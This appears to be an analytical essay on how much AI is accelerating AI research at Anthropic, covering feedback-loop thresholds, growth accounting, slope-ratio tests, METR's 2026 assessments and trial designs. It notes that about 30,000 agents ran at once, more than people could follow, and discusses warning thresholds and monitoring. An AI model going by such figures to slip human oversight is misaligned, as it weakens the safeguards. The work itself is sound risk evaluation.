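Equal increases in the index can also have very different effects on the speedup. If supervising took no time and nothing else changed, raising the index from 1% to 26% would increase the speedup from 1.01x to 1.35x, while raising it from 74% to 99% would increase the speedup from 3.8x to 100x. A company could therefore automate most of its research and speed up relatively little, then speed up far more as it automated the last few tasks.

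A reader commenting on Redwood Research's post also objects that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If agents do many extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, AI's share rises even if those tasks are worth little. Another comment quotes Redwood Research's earlier guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of the extra code would have very little value.

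The index is more informative about oversight. If Claude leads a quarter of the research, a person may have done no more for that quarter than write a prompt and supervise the result. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, so people couldn't have followed most of their work as it happened.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

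Whether AI progress could keep accelerating on its own depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research on the next. To calibrate their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three elasticities, whose product has to exceed 1 when staff and computing power stay fixed:

(algorithms from research input) × (research input from capabilities) × (capabilities from algorithms) > 1

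The ratio λ/β relates growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research input. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that both have been tripling each year.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the term for capabilities from algorithms at 6.5, so multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to a model's score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power, and it assumes that doubling efficiency raises the score as much as doubling computing power.

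There is almost no direct evidence about the remaining term, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the process to sustain itself. Each extra point would have to raise research input by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Suppose a model improves by one point and research input rises by that much. Algorithmic efficiency eventually ends up about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is worth one more point. That point raises research input by another 15%, and the cycle continues.

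To see whether AI research is close to this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed AI gave no uplift at the start of the period and a 4x uplift at the end. The average gain per point is then ln 4 / 16, or 0.087, which they round to 9%. At that rate, one extra point leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points.

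They call this calculation very rough and believe the true figure for the period was probably lower than 9%. They think the 4x is very likely an overestimate. The calculation also treats uplift for researchers as if it raised all research input, including experimental compute, and it combines a 4x from staff using Mythos Preview with 16 points for Opus 4.8. With Redwood's guess of 1.55x instead of 4x, the gain falls to 2.7% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required uplift of about 12x.

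However, an average over 16 points can hide a much larger recent gain. If uplift really doubled between two models four points apart, the gain over that stretch would be ln 2 / 4, or 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to increase as models improve. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

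The 15% threshold is uncertain too. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Research input needed per index point |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% |
| λ/β is 0.83, as for the chess engine Stockfish | 19% |
| Efficiency adds fewer points, as in Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models | 25% |

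The tenfold figure comes from an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues themselves cite. If it is right and research input has only tripled each year, the 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If research input has also grown tenfold, because of the recent surge in AI labour, the threshold goes back to 15%. So the calibration is weak evidence that AI research has not reached the threshold, and we can infer little from it about how far away the threshold is.

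A feedback loop can also speed up research a lot even if it can't sustain itself. With λ/β at 1 and a gain of 9% per point, the loop would eventually make algorithms improve at least 2.3 times as fast as they would without it, as long as staff and computing power keep growing. With a gain of 2.7% per point, this multiple could be as low as 1.2. An AI developer could therefore double its pace and still need new chips and staff to maintain it.

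A loop that passes the test today may soon fail it. If AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training, the rest eventually become the bottleneck. For example, if two processes each use half the computation in training, and AI makes one of them 8 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.78 times as efficient, by Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a hard limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient by using the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect both effects to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows.

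One METR experiment is consistent with this. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

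Other feedback loops could make up for some of these limits. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power and data to produce still better models. The calibration leaves this loop out by holding computing power fixed. Chips take time to build and install, so this loop works more slowly than one that runs on software alone.

Cunningham and colleagues think the most useful evidence would come from a randomised trial of how much more research people get done with a more capable model. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a laboratory could give each model to half its researchers and see whether those with the newer one got 15% more done. Surveys are unlikely to detect such a small difference, since Anthropic's staff gave widely varying answers about the same model. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of researchers' output were 0.5, a trial would need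 about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

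## Attribution: how much of a change in pace is due to AI

If a laboratory's pace doubles, AI may account for only part of the change. The rest could come from more computers, more staff or a good idea that a person had. Two assessments of Anthropic in 2026 reached different conclusions about the cause. In April, Anthropic found that its models' capabilities were rising at between 1.9 and 4.3 times their earlier pace, and attributed the increase to human research. In November, METR found that they were rising at 1.9 times their earlier pace, and attributed most of the increase to AI. The assessments cover different periods, so both could be right, but most of the evidence behind them is confidential.

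### Growth accounting

Economists usually handle attribution with growth accounting. They estimate how much of a rise in output came from each input they can measure, and credit the rest to productivity growth.

Suppose an economy's output grows by 4% in a year. Labour makes up 70% of costs and grows by 1%, which contributes 0.7 points. Capital makes up 30% and grows by 4%, which contributes 1.2 points. The remaining 2.1 points are the residual, which includes the effects of new technology, better management and good weather, as well as any errors in the other numbers. If capital really grew by 6%, because statisticians missed some improvements in computers, it contributed 1.8 points and the residual was 1.5 points.

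The residual, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a measure of our ignorance, is often large. *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (Solow, 1957) attributed to it about seven-eighths of the growth in US output per hour over four decades.

A laboratory could estimate AI's contribution in the same way. Suppose its pace doubles while its staff grows 1.5-fold and its experimental compute doubles. If the elasticities are 0.3 for staff and 0.6 for compute, staff account for a factor of 1.13 and compute for 1.52. Their product is 1.71, which leaves a residual of 2/1.71, or 1.17x, to attribute to AI. But if experimental compute really grew 2.5-fold, the residual is only 1.02x, so a 25% error in one input nearly eliminates AI's estimated contribution. The residual would also include the effect of an unusually good idea from a researcher, which would be wrongly credited to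 AI. If ideas got harder to find over the year, the residual would understate AI's contribution.

Many estimates of algorithmic efficiency are residuals too. Researchers measure how much models improved, subtract what larger training runs can explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. This works if a better algorithm saves the same fraction of computation at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this isn't always true. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but the important innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they eventually accounted for came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation.

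For example, a new algorithm might halve the computation for a small training run but cut it by 95% for a run a thousand times larger. A laboratory that adopts the algorithm and later buys a thousand times as much computing power would record another tenfold gain in efficiency without discovering anything new. If it had started using AI in the meantime, it could easily attribute the gain to AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller measure of algorithmic progress than their 700-fold figure would account for this dependence on scale.

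### Shares that depend on the order

Even perfect data may not give a single answer. Suppose the pace of progress is the square root of compute × AI labour. Both start at 1 and both quadruple, so the pace rises from 1 to 4. AI's share of this gain of 3 depends on how we calculate it:

| Method | Calculation | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI labour first, then compute | AI takes the pace from 1 to 2 | One third |
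| Add compute first, then AI labour | AI takes the pace from 2 to 4 | Two thirds |
| Use logarithms | Each input doubles the pace | Half |

The range is wider if neither input is useful without the other. If the pace equals the smaller of the two inputs, AI labour accounts for none of the gain when it is added first and all of it when it is added last.

In ordinary language, a change is due to AI if it would not have happened without AI. Anthropic's policy partly follows this meaning, since one of its two baselines is the rate the company would expect without significant contributions from AI. Applying a threshold worded this way means comparing the actual pace with the pace if AI were removed and everything else stayed the same, which is equivalent to adding AI last. In the example, removing AI would reduce the pace from 4 to 2, so AI doubles it.

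The pace would also fall from 4 to 2 without the extra compute. Removing either AI or the extra compute would eliminate two thirds of the gain, so their shares add up to four thirds. That would be a problem if we had to divide the credit between them, but a safety threshold depends only on how much AI adds.

"Without AI" can still mean two things. It can mean that a laboratory loses its models tomorrow but keeps its present staff and computers. It can also mean that AI had never been useful for research, in which case the laboratory might have hired more people and might have had less revenue to spend on chips. The first meaning is better for judging how much the present pace depends on AI.

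On a strict reading, the policy's no-AI baseline also makes the threshold harder to meet when other causes are speeding up research. Suppose the pace of research doubles, and half of the gain would disappear without AI. The pace without AI would then be 1.5 times its old level, so AI makes research only 1.33 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.5). The pace would have to reach three times its old level to be double the pace without AI. A company can therefore truthfully say that AI caused half of a doubling when AI's effect is far below 2x.

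### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced the slope-ratio test, a way to detect acceleration. Anthropic plots its models' scores over time on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and chooses a breakpoint. It then fits one straight line to the models before the breakpoint and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic uses only each model's highest-scoring configuration and leaves out models that did not advance the frontier, so the test relies on few points.

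Anthropic ran the test with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, reports that the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview.

A later breakpoint gives a larger ratio because it spreads the same jump over less time. Suppose a laboratory has been gaining 15 points a year, and its newest model lands 6 points above the line. If the later line runs from the breakpoint to the newest model, the results are:

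| Time from breakpoint to newest model | Later slope, points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 51 | 3.4 |
| 4 months | 33 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 21 | 1.4 |

Release dates affect the ratio for the same reason. If the model in the first row had come out two months later and still been just as far above the line, the ratio would have been 2.2 instead of 3.4.

A new model that does unusually well can also look like a break even if the trend hasn't changed. Anthropic checked for this by refitting the index at each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It also tried removing groups of benchmarks and models. It concluded that the trend bent upwards at Mythos Preview, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

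A bend in the trend doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic can say very little about this publicly because the research is secret, but it gave outside reviewers more detail. The interviews are good evidence of where the main ideas came from, but weaker evidence of how AI affected the pace. A researcher might not count it as significant help if AI wrote some of the code for testing an idea, even though that may have gotten the idea into the final model weeks sooner.

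Anthropic also looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias from following up only positive claims. A check like this can reduce AI's credit but can't find contributions that nobody noticed.

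Anthropic's third argument was that the fourfold uplift translates into less than a doubling of overall progress, a conversion Redwood disputes. Staff reported that uplift with Mythos Preview, and had reported less with the models available while they were building it. If the conversion is right, AI therefore sped up progress even less during that period, which makes the argument stronger when applied to the bend.

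Finally, Anthropic pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the scores can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up later research. That is a good reason not to use the test to classify Mythos Preview, but it doesn't help determine what caused the bend.

In one outside test of what Mythos Preview might contribute, testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with those four, test them and implement them. The problem was well defined and easy to check, unlike most research problems.

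### A faster trend or a larger model?

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. This is the best available evidence that the jump might be a one-off, but it didn't affect the slope ratio, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't count as a frontier model.

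If Anthropic's research as a whole had sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless it was nearly finished by then. A larger training run is a simpler explanation. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview is a single data point, and suggests it might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating.

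A training run 2.5 to 4.3 times larger than the trend would predict could account for all 5.8 points. This estimate assumes that Anthropic's points are about the same size as those on Epoch's index, where 13 points are worth between 7.5 and 26 times as much computation on the two conversions discussed earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that Anthropic used around 10^27 operations to train the model. The essay notes that this is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict, though it could still be above the trend for Anthropic. It tentatively concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

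People also disagree about the size of the jump. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used Claude to help convert the model's score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. According to the essay, this conversion is doubtful because at least one of the older scores in it does not match the public figure.

Later models make the one-off explanation less convincing. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the July model of that name scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index. It was the first Opus on the higher trend line that began with Mythos Preview. So the gains were not confined to one unusually large model, although the techniques behind that model may have taken three months to reach a cheaper one.

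### From "not yet" to a doubling

Anthropic continued to say that it had not met the threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In the system card for Opus 5, it judged that the model did not cross that threshold. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

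In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The September system cards did not report a doubling either. In the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and judged the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the Opus 5.5 card. That is a lower limit, so it doesn't contradict the doubling METR reported six weeks later.

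METR published its main report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review. Zvi quotes its central estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that the past year's benchmark gains equalled those of the two years before it. METR's overall judgment compares the present pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, so the new doubling comes on top of an earlier one.

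The estimate relies partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace changed only once, in a single step at Mythos Preview. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

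METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the present acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, previously the leading alternative explanation for Mythos Preview, was not the cause. Other possible causes are better data, more experimental compute, more staff and human ideas. METR had information on some of these, such as headcounts and records of which employees had contributed to progress. It also found interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace. On average, staff using the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. This would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast under the Redwood conversion and about 1.6 times as fast under the lower reconstruction of Anthropic's conversion, so the survey is consistent with a doubling but also with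 quite different figures.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves on some points. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Chan and Huamani quote him defending the redactions on the grounds that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR much more about what caused the change in pace than about the pace itself.

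Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On the strict reading, METR's numbers do not quite show this. If AI accounts for half to all of the gain, the pace in October was 1.3 to 1.9 times what it would have been without AI. The interval around the 1.9 is wide enough that the result could be above two. When Anthropic announced five days later that it had met the threshold, it relied on what it expects from future models, which the policy allows.

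### Lags and borrowed ideas

Attribution is also difficult because a firm's productivity this year depends on research from many earlier years and on research by other firms, an effect economists call spillovers. Griliches discussed both problems in comparing a firm's research spending with its productivity in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (1979).

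Lags are shorter in AI research than in most industries, but they still matter when tools change every few months. Suppose a laboratory gets a new AI assistant in January. Its researchers test ideas with it until March, the best ideas go into a training run that lasts until June, and the model comes out in August. Someone who compares that model with the tools staff use in August will credit the wrong assistant. If AI's help is growing quickly, the latest model's score also understates how fast research is moving now. The staff who reported being 12 times as productive were describing work that will mostly show up in later models.

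The public sees the results even later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Four days earlier, METR had published an assessment that drew on internal models finished as early as July.

Spillovers can make AI's contribution look larger or smaller than it is. If a rival publishes a better training method, a laboratory speeds up without increasing its own inputs, and growth accounting would attribute the gain to its own AI tools. Reasoning models are one method that spread through the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data it had not seen. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.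 A developer that adopted the idea from elsewhere would have sped up whether or not AI was helping its researchers.

The opposite error, giving AI too little credit, is also possible, because a rival may have found its new method with AI's help. Companies that copy the method then count it as an outside idea, even though AI sped up the industry as a whole. Comparing companies only partly solves this. If they all speed up together, the cause could be a shared idea or good coding models that they all got at about the same time.

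### Late detection and false alarms

Few models advance the frontier, so a company has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Anthropic used only eight models to fit its line up to Opus 4.6.

Suppose a company's models normally gain 13 points a year and scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, partly because of measurement error and partly because some models are larger than others. The company raises an alarm when a model is a certain distance above the old trend:

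| Distance above trend that triggers the alarm | Chance of at least one false alarm in eight models | Time for a doubled pace to bring a typical model that far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 75% | 2.8 months |
| 6 points | 17% | 5.5 months |
| 9 points | 1% | 8.3 months |

The delay from research to finished model adds to these times. If that delay is six months, a company using the 6-point rule would typically notice the change almost a year after AI began to double the pace of its research. Waiting for a second model to confirm the result would further reduce false alarms but take longer. Under a 3-point rule, Mythos Preview would have set off the alarm in April, and Opus 4.7 would have seemed to cancel it nine days later.

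Anthropic's case suggests the delay can be substantial. According to METR, the July models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, almost four months passed before the company's announcement. At twice the normal pace, research would advance in that time as much as it normally does in nearly eight months.

A false alarm also does harm. The company spends money on security and monitoring that it didn't yet need, and some of its researchers lose time. After repeated false alarms, staff and governments may stop paying attention. But a company can end most of these measures once it finds that the alarm was false, whereas it can't recover months spent without safeguards. It therefore makes sense to trigger measures early if they are cheap or useful anyway, such as logging what AI systems do, and to require stronger evidence for measures that would greatly slow research.

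Companies can also measure progress before a model is finished. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR recommended that the company report more leading indicators of AI progress. A company could count how many ideas pass a standard test at moderate scale each month, which would give it results months before a model's release. It would need to check the count against later models, because ideas that work at moderate scale may fail in the final training run.

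### Taking the tools away

Trends can't show what would have happened without AI, however many models they include. A randomised trial of the kind Cunningham and colleagues propose would come closer, and staggered access is a practical way to run one. For example, a laboratory with 40 research teams could give a new model to 20 teams chosen at random in January and to the other 20 in April. It would then compare how many improvements from each group passed the same test. A new data centre or a rival's publication would affect both groups, so neither would distort the comparison.

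This design avoids some of the problems METR had in its second trial, where developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A laboratory can record all of a team's work, so nobody chooses which tasks to include. Fewer people should object, since they would wait only three months for the new model and could use the old one in the meantime.

The teams can still affect one another. If the early group shares its discoveries, the others benefit and the difference between the groups shrinks. If the early group runs so many experiments that the others have to wait for computers, the difference grows. Suppose the new model raises the early group's output from 20 improvements to 30, but the other group's falls from 20 to 15 because it gets less computing time. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the model doubled output, when it raised the early group's output only 1.5-fold.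 Giving every team a fixed amount of computing power prevents this. The experiment then measures how much a better model raises output with the same staff and computers.

Staggered access shows only the difference between one model and the next. To learn what AI adds in total, a laboratory would have to do without it for a while. A forced pause, for instance after a security incident, comes closest to the comparison that "due to AI" implies, but it can understate or overstate AI's contribution. A laboratory that has 300 experiments waiting and can run 100 a week would keep its computers busy for three weeks, so the pause would seem to have no effect. After that, output might fall below its level before AI, because people are out of practice and have to work with code that AI wrote and nobody fully understands. Staff may also be busy dealing with whatever caused the pause.

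What we can learn from a pause also depends on what it restricts. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, researchers could still use AI on other projects, so the episode was little evidence of what they would achieve without AI.

A planned withdrawal would be more informative. The laboratory could take AI tools away from a few randomly chosen teams for long enough to use up the queue of experiments, and ignore results from the first weeks, while people readjust. If AI has doubled the laboratory's pace, doing this to a tenth of the teams for six weeks would set it back about two days.
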